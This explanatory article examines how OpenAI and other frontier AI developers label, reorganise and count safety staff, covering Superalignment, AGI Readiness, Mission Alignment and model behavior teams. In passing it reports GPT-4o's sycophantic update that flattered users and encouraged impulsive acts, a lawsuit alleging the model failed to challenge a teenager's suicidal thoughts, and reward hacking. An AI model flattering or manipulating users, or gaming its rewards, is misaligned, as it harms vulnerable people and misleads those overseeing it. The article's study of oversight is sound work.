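# Renamed safety teams and changing definitions of safety at frontier AI developers

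## What a safety team is and how staff are counted

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, employ people to keep those systems from causing harm. Many of these people work in teams with names like Safety, Alignment or Preparedness. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophic harm, and had given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that nobody disputed who now did the work.

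A safety unit is any team or department that the company itself labels as doing safety, alignment, preparedness, responsibility or similar work. The company can change either the label or the work without changing the other. Counting OpenAI's safety staff by adding up its safety teams therefore gives a lower total under the newspaper's version than under the company's, even if everyone's job is the same in both.

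### What companies put under safety

Alignment research tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's undated job posting *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes a group that looks for ways future systems could go wrong long before they can do damage, partly by building demonstrations of bad cases. Other alignment researchers try to read a model's internal computations (mechanistic interpretability) or look for ways to supervise a system whose work is too long or too hard for a person to check (scalable oversight). In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of Claude) and Google DeepMind had published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine categories.

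Staff who test for dangerous capabilities check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network, or speed up AI research with little human help. According to OpenAI's job posting *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, its Preparedness team measures capabilities but also keeps safeguards on track to meet future threats, sets targets for those safeguards, and works with other staff to reach the targets.

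Safeguards against misuse are the filters and defenses around a product. They include classifiers, which are models that flag or block dangerous requests, and defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its restrictions. Model behavior and content policy staff write rules for what the model should do in ordinary use, such as when to refuse, how to handle a political question, and how much to flatter. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public rule book, runs to about 28,000 words, according to *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. OpenAI also gives the Spec to the people who rate model answers during training, so staff who edit it are also changing a training tool.

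Responsible AI usually means work on fairness, privacy, transparency and social harm in AI products, and companies often organize it separately from alignment. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses the term more broadly for the practices that keep AI safe, fair and beneficial, which makes safety part of responsible AI.

Security staff protect a company's systems, especially the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Lately, security staff have also had to consider risks from the company's own models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors its internal coding agents and alerts staff to actions that go against a user's intent or break security policy. The same monitor therefore covers both alignment and security problems.

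### Where the line falls

Companies draw the boundary of safety in different places, and a survey question shows how different. For its July 2026 index the Future of Life Institute asked developers to name any teams that focus primarily on technical AI safety research, and to give the approximate number of technical staff in each. Four of the answers were these:

| Developer | Teams it named | Technical staff |
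|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Several teams under the heads of Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams and projects, among them Preparedness | No number |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | No number |
| Meta | A preparedness, red teaming and alignment team; an AI security team | No number |
| Z.ai | A Safety Center | "10+" |

Meta included a security team in its list, while OpenAI described its security work in a separate box for additional comments. Most of OpenAI's list is research and evaluation, whereas Z.ai, a Chinese developer, named a center that works on immediate product safety, such as jailbreak prevention and classifiers.

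The perimeter of a count is the set of units or roles it includes, and Z.ai's answers show how a change in perimeter makes counts hard to compare. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the company, answering as Zhipu AI, declined the question as confidential. Five months later, for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), it named an evaluation team, a safety team and a post-training team, with a combined staff of 20 to 30. A later answer named the Safety Center and gave a figure of "10+". These figures don't establish that Z.ai cut its staff by half or more, because the later answer leaves out the post-training team, Z.ai gave no reason for the difference, and a staff of 25 would fit both answers.

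OpenAI's lists have a similar gap. In December 2025 it named seven subteams and projects to the Future of Life Institute, and in July 2026 it added an eighth, Preparedness. But OpenAI had published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, its written policy for severe risks, in April 2025, so the longer list is weak evidence that it created anything new between the two surveys.

Outsiders who count a company's safety work have to decide for themselves what to include. When the Future of Life Institute tallied companies' safety publications, it included work on interpretability and on testing for dangerous capabilities, but excluded papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A researcher who works only on making models more truthful could therefore belong to her company's safety team and add nothing to that tally.

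### Departments and reporting lines

Frontier developers seldom publish a full organization chart, so outsiders infer the structure from job postings, survey answers and press reports. Team names vary, but the main divisions are much the same across companies. Research staff develop new methods and train the base model on enormous amounts of data, which is called pre-training. Post-training staff then shape how the model follows instructions, what it refuses and what tone it takes. Product teams build the applications and services that customers pay for. Policy staff deal with governments and often help write the usage rules, and security staff protect the company.

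All of these include safety work. OpenAI has a department called Safety Systems, but one of its teams works on the earliest stage of training. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* gives that team's goal as building "safer, more capable base models". Another team, described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations*, creates training methods, environments and data for AI agents, which is close to what post-training staff do. An outsider would have trouble telling from the job descriptions alone which department either team belonged to.

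The chart does establish the reporting line, the chain of managers to whom a team answers. These managers divide the budget, which at an AI company includes computing time for experiments, approve new positions, and rate and promote existing staff. They also speak for the team when executives decide whether to release a model. Suppose testers find, five days before a launch, that the new model gives useful help with growing a pathogen. A head of safety could take the finding to the chief executive, whereas a head of product would have to weigh it while also having a launch date to meet. TNW made a related point about OpenAI, that when a named team is responsible for judging whether a model is too dangerous, regulators and reporters know afterwards whom to ask.

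A reporting line shows only part of how a company oversees safety. OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, the committee oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Formal structure can also diverge from practice, a gap that organizational researchers call decoupling.

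### Five kinds of change

A hypothetical developer renames its ten-person AI Safety team "Trustworthy AI". The manager, staff and projects stay the same, but a researcher who searches the company's website for teams with "safety" in the name now misses all ten people.

The developer can also merge units. For example, it could combine six red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, with nine content-policy writers in a fifteen-person Safety department. If nobody had counted the policy writers as safety staff before, the safety headcount would rise by nine without any new hires.

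Dissolving a unit and dispersing its staff is harder to interpret from outside. Suppose a developer closes an eight-person evaluations team, moves three members to post-training and three to product, and the other two resign. The safety teams have shrunk by eight people, but the company has shrunk by only two. Whether the six who stayed still test models depends on what their new managers ask them to do. Press accounts can blur the difference between reassigning staff and cutting them. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026) reported "staff cuts", while TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

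A developer can also move an intact unit under product or research. For example, an eleven-person misuse team might keep its name and members, while its head, who used to report to a vice president for safety, now reports to the head of product. The number of safety teams stays the same, but a different person now sets the team's budget and argues its case before a release.

Finally, a developer can change which staff it counts as "safety" while everyone keeps the same manager and tasks. If it starts counting its twenty fraud investigators, the safety figure in its annual report rises from 40 to 60. If it stops counting fifteen privacy engineers the next year, the figure falls to 45. A reclassification is a change in a count that comes from moving or relabeling staff, with no hiring, departures or change in the work.

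Real reorganizations tend to mix several of these, and people often leave or change jobs along the way, so it helps to ask separately about the name, the reporting line, the people and the work.

### Three ways to count

"How many people work on safety here" has at least three reasonable meanings. A unit count includes everyone employed in the company's safety units. A role count includes everyone whose job is mainly safety, whatever unit they sit in. An effort count adds up the shares of working time that staff spend on safety, so two people who each spend half their week on it count as one.

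Take a single evaluator who works in a safety unit and spends all five days of her week testing models for dangerous capabilities. The company moves her into a product team. At first she spends three days a week on the same tests and two on ordinary product quality. A year later the product deadlines have tightened and the proportions have flipped. If "mainly" means more than half of her time, she counts like this:

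| Her situation | Unit count | Role count | Effort count |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the safety unit, five days a week on safety | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| In the product team, three days a week on safety | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| In the product team, two days a week on safety | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

On the day of the move, the unit count falls by one safety worker, the role count does not change, and the effort count falls by two days a week. Over the following year, her testing falls by a further day a week. The unit count does not change, but the role count falls by one because safety work now takes up less than half her time.

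A unit count can also include too many people or too few. It includes the safety department's recruiter and project manager, who do no testing or research. Both unit and role counts leave out five post-training engineers who each spend one day a week on refusals. An effort count includes their combined time as one full-time worker.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies for something close to a unit count of technical staff. It requested "full-time equivalent" numbers, which sounds like an effort count, but told companies to count each person once, by primary team. This choice is understandable because team membership is the easiest for companies to report and for outsiders to check. A role count needs job descriptions, and a title like "member of technical staff", which is common at AI companies, gives little indication of what a person does.

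Counting effort requires time records or estimates from managers. Even good records would not settle what counts as safety work. A researcher who filters training data to build a "safer, more capable" base model is doing one piece of work for two purposes, and she may have no sensible way to say what share of her week was safety work.

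## OpenAI's Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams

Between May 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI closed three teams it had set up with far more capable AI in mind. Superalignment did technical research, AGI Readiness did policy research and advised executives, and Mission Alignment promoted the company's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. News outlets have called each of the three a safety team, but they disagree on which teams count as one.

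### Superalignment and its computing budget

OpenAI announced Superalignment on July 5, 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), pointed to a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a chatbot to behave. In this method, people judge a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. They could not reliably judge the answers of a superintelligence, a system much smarter than any human, and OpenAI wrote that it had no other way to steer or control one.

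The Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then run it at very large scale to work on the rest of the alignment problem. The team first needed a training method in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for people to judge alone. It then had to check the trained model by searching automatically for bad behavior and for signs of problems in the model's internal computations. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years.

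Much of the Superalignment team already worked on alignment at OpenAI. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported Leike's tweet that most of the previous alignment team had joined. That earlier team had also been trying to train AI systems to do alignment research, so the new team's central goal predated the launch. The launch was therefore partly a reclassification of existing staff and work. Suppose, hypothetically, that 15 of the first 20 members came from the old team. A count of people in safety teams would then rise by at most five, and a count of people in safety roles perhaps by less, since some of those five could have been doing safety work in their old teams.

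In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. Compute is processing capacity on the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Because the promised amount was fixed, it would shrink as a share of OpenAI's total compute as the company bought more. If the total quadrupled, the promised amount would be only 5% of it. OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute to the problem, so compute that teams other than Superalignment used on it could arguably count toward the 20%.

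Less than a year later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company had never kept the promise, citing six people familiar with the team's work. They said that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and that researchers who needed more between budgets could request extra "flex" compute. Management routinely turned down Superalignment's flex requests, even though the team's total never came near 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI replied to Kahn.

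One source told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20%, and gave three ways to read the promise. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, they would work out like this:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% in every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1% a year at first, the rest at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

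The New Yorker later found that the team received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. This is far too little for either of the first two readings, but it fits the first year of the back-loaded one. OpenAI could have claimed to be on schedule, at least until it closed the team within that first year. The New Yorker's percentage may refer to the company's total at the time, not the July 2023 amount. If the total had doubled by then, the team would have had two to four units, still short of the five that the middle reading requires.

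Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing equity in the company, and the New Yorker may have talked to some of the same people. But when Leike resigned a few days before Kahn's article, he said under his own name that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". His statement is evidence of a shortage, though not of any particular percentage.

A staff count would not have shown any of this. In early 2024 the team still had its name and more than two dozen people, and the previous December it had published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Before any reorganization, OpenAI's practice already differed from its public commitment, which organizational researchers call decoupling.

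### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever also sat on OpenAI's board, and in November 2023 he voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. According to Kahn's sources, he never came back to work and had no part in directing Superalignment after that month, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. They described him as the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win its arguments over compute. Five said the shortages got worse after the board fight, but one disagreed and said the team had been short from the start.

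Leike resigned within days of Sutskever's departure and explained why in a series of posts on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. Goldman (2024) quoted the end of the thread, where Leike told OpenAI's employees to act with the gravitas their work called for and said he was counting on them to change the culture. He later joined Anthropic.

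In reply, Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, as Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported. In a longer answer, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They wanted safety work to involve "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing", and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more testing of the models then under development and less theory about future ones. If he was right, OpenAI was changing its safety work as well as its team structure, because Superalignment had focused entirely on future models.

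OpenAI gave a gentler account of the closure. It told Bloomberg News that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, instead of keeping it as a standalone team, to help the company reach its safety goals, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). It told Axios that this had begun "weeks ago". In Kahn's version, after both leaders quit, the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Both versions could be true if managers had started moving projects before they told everyone. But they suggest different causes, since a change already under way in April looks like a decision about structure, while one that followed the resignations looks more like a way of coping with them. Neither Axios nor Kahn gives a date for the decision.

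The critics Axios described think a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work resources and a say in decisions. Superalignment doesn't support that view well, because it was a dedicated team led by the chief scientist and by most accounts still didn't get the resources. It doesn't support the company's case for integration either, because integration moved the researchers into a research organization whose vice president had been relaying the refusals. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes was open to the new arrangement but wrote that critics had good reason to doubt it would put enough weight on safety.

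### Where the members went

John Schulman, another co-founder, became OpenAI's lead for alignment. His colleague Barret Zoph wrote in a farewell note, printed in Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* (2024), that Schulman had helped build the company's post-training team from scratch. So the new alignment lead came from the side of the company that prepares models for release. He left for Anthropic in August 2024, after about three months in the job.

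The other 25 or so are much harder to trace. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, but he didn't say how many.

If none of the receiving teams counted as safety units, the closure and the two resignations reduced the number of people in safety units by about 27. The number of people working mainly on safety fell by at least one, for Leike, or by two if it still included Sutskever, who had apparently not worked on the project for six months. It also fell by however many of the other 25 now mainly did something else, which could be almost none or almost all of them. By July 2026 the label had returned in some form, with OpenAI listing teams under the heading "Alignment" when the Future of Life Institute asked about its safety research.

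### Kokotajlo's estimate

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on issues related to AGI safety, and that only about 16 were left. He didn't think those who left had coordinated. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said.

His figure of 16 was roughly a count of people by role. It included those concerned with keeping a future AGI from causing catastrophe, whatever team they were on, but not staff who worked on the safety of models OpenAI was already selling. Someone who moved from Superalignment to another research team and continued the same project would still be counted.

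The count fell by 14 people, from 30 to 16. Goldman names ten who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. If all ten were on Kokotajlo's list, four people remain unnamed, or three if he counted himself. Nobody has published the list, so outsiders can't tell who they were, or whether he included Schulman, who had a post-training background, in the original 30.

Rounding also matters. Someone speaking from memory might describe either a drop from 28 to 18 (a 36% loss) or one from 32 to 14 (a 56% loss) as "about 30" to "about 16". Kahn's reporting from May allows a partial check. Kahn reported about 25 people remaining in Superalignment, the two leaders, and at least six more safety researchers who had recently left various teams. That adds up to at least 33 or so, not counting anyone still doing such research elsewhere in the company. Either Kokotajlo's 30 was low or he left out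 some people whom Kahn included.

Kokotajlo had also been gone for four months. He still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI, and presumably got his figure for those remaining from them. By then he was a public critic of the company, which is more reason to be careful with his explanation (that AGI safety staff were "increasingly marginalized") than with his headcount, which former colleagues could have contradicted. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record, but offered no number. Kokotajlo's estimate can support only a rough range, a loss of between a third and a little over half. It also counts only departures, not any people OpenAI hired for the same work in those months.

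### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior advisor for AGI readiness, announced on October 23, 2024 that he was leaving that Friday after more than six years. Fortune (2024) described his team's task as thinking about policies to help both the company and society prepare for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that he had led a Policy Research team and then AGI Readiness. He credited the two teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming and driving its first several system cards, the documents OpenAI publishes about a model's tests and known risks. The teams also published research on AI regulation, AI agents and the governance of computing hardware.

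In his last role at OpenAI, Brundage distinguished between whether the company was ready to handle increasingly powerful AI and whether the world was. He advised executives and the board on the first question. Red teaming and system cards would count as safety work under almost any definition. The research on how the world should prepare is harder to classify, and some of it was economics. Shortly before Brundage left, OpenAI moved AGI Readiness's Economic Research sub-team, led by Pamela Mishkin, to Ronnie Chatterji, its new chief economist. A count of safety staff that included all of AGI Readiness would have fallen after the move, even though the economists presumably went on studying the same things.

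Brundage wrote that the rest of the team would be spread across other teams, and that he was working with Joshua Achiam to hand over some projects to a new team called Mission Alignment. He gave no headcount and named no other destinations, so the rough calculation that works for Superalignment isn't possible here. At least one job seems to have disappeared with the unit. A researcher who had worked with Brundage on tests for dangerous capabilities and on the governance of AI agents later left, and told colleagues there no longer seemed to be a place at OpenAI for that kind of work.

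Brundage gave three reasons for leaving and said they were hard to rank. He lacked time for research he thought important, and the limits on what he could publish had become too much. He wanted to be more independent, because he thought people were right to question policy ideas from a company with a financial stake. He had also already told the executives and the board a fair amount of what he thought they needed to do. Fortune reported that OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on what he could publish. His own account was milder. He attributed the constraints partly to how closely the world now reads anything OpenAI publishes, called some limits reasonable, and said he had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy.

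Critics picked up on Brundage's statement that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". Some saw his departure as the end of an older generation of safety and governance staff at the company. Brundage added that OpenAI's leaders would not find the statement controversial, and that being ready today is a separate question from being on track to be ready in time. He also encouraged people to work there.

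Brundage's post supports a fairly undramatic account, in which he had given most of his advice and his colleagues took their projects elsewhere. But he named no successor for the job of telling the board how ready the company was. That job is harder to divide than research, which a team can share out among five other teams without much loss, because the value of advice to a board depends on someone having the whole picture and the standing to present it.

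### Mission Alignment

OpenAI had created Mission Alignment a month earlier, on September 25, 2024, the day Murati, McGrew and Zoph all announced that they were leaving. Altman gave Achiam the new post of Head of Mission Alignment in a note to staff about who would replace them. Neowin published the note in full. Achiam was to work across the company to get all its parts, including its culture, in place to succeed at the mission. He would report directly to Altman, which on paper was about as good a reporting line as a head of safety could have.

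It is less clear that he was a head of safety. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* (2026) first reported that OpenAI had closed the team and transferred its seven employees to other teams. It described the team's purpose as promoting the company's stated mission, while TechCrunch, relying on a job posting, described the team's work as technical alignment.

These would be very different jobs. They are easy to confuse because "alignment" in the team's name refers to keeping a company in line with its purpose, while in Superalignment's name it referred to keeping a model in line with its users and developers. A job posting is good evidence of what a manager hoped to hire for, but it doesn't show what the seven existing employees did. OpenAI (2026), in a biography on its event site, described Achiam as supporting the company in "defining and evangelizing the mission", which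 agrees with Platformer and with Altman's original note. Still, Achiam had joined OpenAI as a safety researcher, and his team was due to take over some of AGI Readiness's projects, so someone on it probably did some safety research.

Whether the team's seven members belonged in a count of safety staff depends on the counting method. A count of technical safety research should probably have left the team out from the start, so its closure would not change the total. A count of units by name would have included all seven because of the word "alignment", and would now lose all seven. A count by role depends on what each person did. If two of the seven (again an invented number) had spent most of their time on inherited safety projects, it would have included those two, and would still include them if they took the projects to their new teams. Any of these methods is defensible if the counter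 applies it both before and after the closure. It would be a mistake to consider the team only when it closes and subtract seven people from a total that never included them.

Journalists differ on which of the teams OpenAI has closed were safety teams. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, treated Mission Alignment as a core safety unit and left AGI Readiness out of a list of earlier closures. Six months later, TNW called Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI had dismantled, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and did not mention Mission Alignment. Combining the two lists gives four closures, but only two if the count is limited to teams that did technical work, and OpenAI disputes one of those. Altman's own usage doesn't settle which teams count, since he told the New Yorker, as Tech Brew reported, that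 OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

Panda relayed OpenAI's explanation that the closure was routine reorganization, while critics saw it as the loss of another safety team. OpenAI's explanation is easier to accept here than it was for Superalignment, because Mission Alignment was small and had no public commitment of compute, and its leader stayed at the company and didn't accuse anyone of neglecting safety. A skeptic could answer that OpenAI had put one person in charge of holding the whole company to its mission, with direct access to the chief executive, and then closed his team less than a year and a half later. Whether the closure was a loss for safety depends on what the team had changed inside the company, and little about that is public.

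Achiam became chief futurist. In OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* (2026), he said his goal was to study how the world will change in response to AI, and named one colleague, Jason Pruet, a physicist who had spent his career in the US national laboratories and the civil service. They planned to look for both what could go wrong and what could go right, and to study the effects of letting AI systems "think" for longer on a problem, including on market competition and contests between countries. An early paper from this work, written with others at OpenAI, argues that uncertainty about AI's effect on global security is itself a source of strategic risk. The work is close to what AGI Readiness used to do on the world's preparedness, and involves no training or testing of models.

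He left OpenAI in July 2026, about five months into the job and in the same month that the company merged its safety teams into research. According to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga de ejecutivos* (2026), he said that he had been considering leaving for some time and that he could work on AI safety from outside a frontier lab. When he stopped counting as safety staff depends on the definition used. A count of technical safety researchers would have dropped him by September 2024, when he took charge of Mission Alignment. A count based on team names would have dropped him in early 2026, when the team closed. A broad count of roles that included research on AI's risks to society would have kept him until he left the company.

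## OpenAI's model behavior and model policy teams

The same job on two other OpenAI teams could count as safety work under one reasonable definition and product work under another. The Model Behavior team shaped ChatGPT's personality, and the Model Policy team writes rules for how models should handle subjects such as suicide and biological weapons. In 2025, OpenAI moved Model Behavior into Post-Training, which prepares trained models for release. Model Policy stayed in the Safety Systems department.

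### How a written rule becomes behavior

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about his plan to spend his savings on an ice-cream van in a town that already has five. Model behavior staff start by writing down how the model should respond. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so a good answer might be friendly about the idea but mention the five competitors.

Next, they train the model to follow the rule. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model first learns from a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's own answers. One signal could come from a grader, a model that scores answers against written instructions, for example by taking off points for empty praise. Other signals measure whether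 an answer is correct or whether users liked it, and somebody has to decide how much weight each one gets.

Finally, they measure the result. To test for sycophancy, they could show the model the ice-cream plan a few hundred times, half the time as the user's own and half as a stranger's, and compare how often it mentions the competitors. The job in OpenAI's 2026 posting for a *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, Personality* includes turning judgments about a model's behavior into evaluations, graders and changes to training.

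OpenAI has recruited for model behavior work as both alignment work and product work. In an older posting, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Model Behavior*, it described a team that defined models' core behavior with "alignment methods" such as human feedback, improved models' creativity, and developed new interfaces. By August 2025, in *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, the company wanted applicants with both strong product intuition and an understanding of classical alignment problems.

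### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

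In its review, OpenAI traced the problem to post-training. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a hypothetical example, the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If the main signal gets 60% of the weight and the ratings get 40%, the flattering answer wins by 6.6 to 6.4.

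Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process. It launched the update based on the evaluation and user test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

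OpenAI's process at the time treated sycophancy mostly as a matter of product quality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users, although the company also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It treated its personality tests as a proxy for how useful a model was. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI discussed ChatGPT's "default personality" and wrote that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. It filed its later review under "Product". Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, compared that review to a good report on a service outage, with a "personality bug" in place of the outage.

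But the review also gives reasons to call sycophancy a safety problem. OpenAI wrote that it could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior, and that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Someone flattered about an ice-cream van might lose his savings, and a user could die if ChatGPT agrees with her decision to stop taking her medication. The company promised to treat personality, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch in future safety reviews.

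OpenAI's alignment researchers later tested sycophancy alongside more familiar safety problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which they added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, sycophancy, health, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). If one kind of training improves all of these, they may share a cause, which would be a reason to group them together. But health answers also improved, so by the same reasoning, giving accurate medical information would count as alignment work.

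Making a chatbot pleasant can conflict with making it honest. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it advertised the model as less sycophantic, but users found it cold and the company made it friendlier, according to KnowTechie's *OpenAI reshuffles AI personality team, starts new OAI Labs*. A researcher who made the model warmer would be improving the product, and if she also checked that it hadn't become sycophantic again, she would be doing safety work, probably in the same week and with the same reward signals.

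### The move into Post-Training

In August 2025, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the Model Behavior team of about 14 researchers would join Post-Training and report to its lead, Max Schwarzer. TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025) reported that TechCrunch had seen the memo and that a company spokesperson had confirmed the changes. Joanne Jang, the team's founding leader, moved to a new research group called OAI Labs to invent interfaces for working with AI. By most definitions that isn't safety work, so a count of safety roles that had included her would fall by one even though she was still at the company.

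KnowTechie inferred that the timing was linked to the complaints about GPT-5. It also pointed to a lawsuit filed that month by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. They alleged that GPT-4o had failed to push back on his suicidal thoughts.

The team's reporting line certainly changed. Its name survived in a longer form, and by August 2026 OpenAI was hiring for a "Personality & Model Behavior" team within Post-Training. In that posting, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, OpenAI placed the team inside a larger one called Personal AGI and sought people with a passion for "product-driven research". The team's description no longer mentioned alignment. The team wanted to learn how individual users would like ChatGPT to behave and to build models that feel tailored to each one. Two job advertisements are weak evidence of how a team's work changed. But if personalization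 did become the team's main focus, sycophancy could be harder to prevent, because a model trained to suit each user may learn to agree with them.

The old team's work is also now split between teams. OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* describes another Personal AGI team, Model Experience, which shapes ChatGPT's default character through human data, evaluations and reward models. Only one of these teams has "model behavior" in its name, so a search of team names for that phrase would miss the other.

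The April episode gives some support to moving the team. The fault came from how OpenAI combined reward signals in post-training, and people who understood sycophancy could now work on those signals from inside the group that used them. But the manager responsible for finishing a model would also manage people who might say it wasn't ready. It is unclear how much the old arrangement protected them. OpenAI hasn't said which team the testers who had doubts belonged to, but Model Behavior was still separate from Post-Training when the company overruled them. Schwarzer left for Anthropic in March 2026, about seven months after the memo, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026).

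### Model Policy and users in distress

Model policy staff decide how a model should handle a whole class of sensitive requests. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* describes sorting biological and chemical risks into structured categories, which guide training data, tests and monitoring systems.

A policy on suicide could work the same way. The writer might have to distinguish between a nurse who asks about the signs of an overdose, a widower who says he wishes he hadn't woken up, and a teenager who has chosen a method and a date. The model should answer the nurse, keep talking with the widower and ask whether he is safe, and direct the teenager to emergency help while refusing any detail about the method. Researchers could then label example conversations with these categories and train graders on them. Emotional reliance is harder to write rules for, because a user who talks to ChatGPT for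 four hours every night may never send an alarming message.

According to OpenAI figures reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*, roughly three million users showed signs of serious mental health emergencies. More than a million users a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide. If the model responded badly to even 1% of them, that would be more than 10,000 people a week.

Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the Model Policy team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In her last year there, she led research on how models should respond to signs of emotional over-reliance or early mental distress. She called this "a question with almost no established precedents" (quoted in Field, 2026, *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*). She left OpenAI at the end of 2025 and had joined Anthropic's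 alignment team by mid-January.

Two people familiar with Vallone's exit said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT, according to a press report excerpted in Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. She didn't respond to a request for comment. The sources are anonymous, but the difficulty they describe is plausible, since a company that wants people to enjoy its product may be reluctant to make them less attached to it.

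Her departure reduced OpenAI's safety staff by one under any of the three counts. If she kept studying the same question at Anthropic, the two companies' combined count would stay the same, but her work would now be classed as "alignment" instead of "policy".

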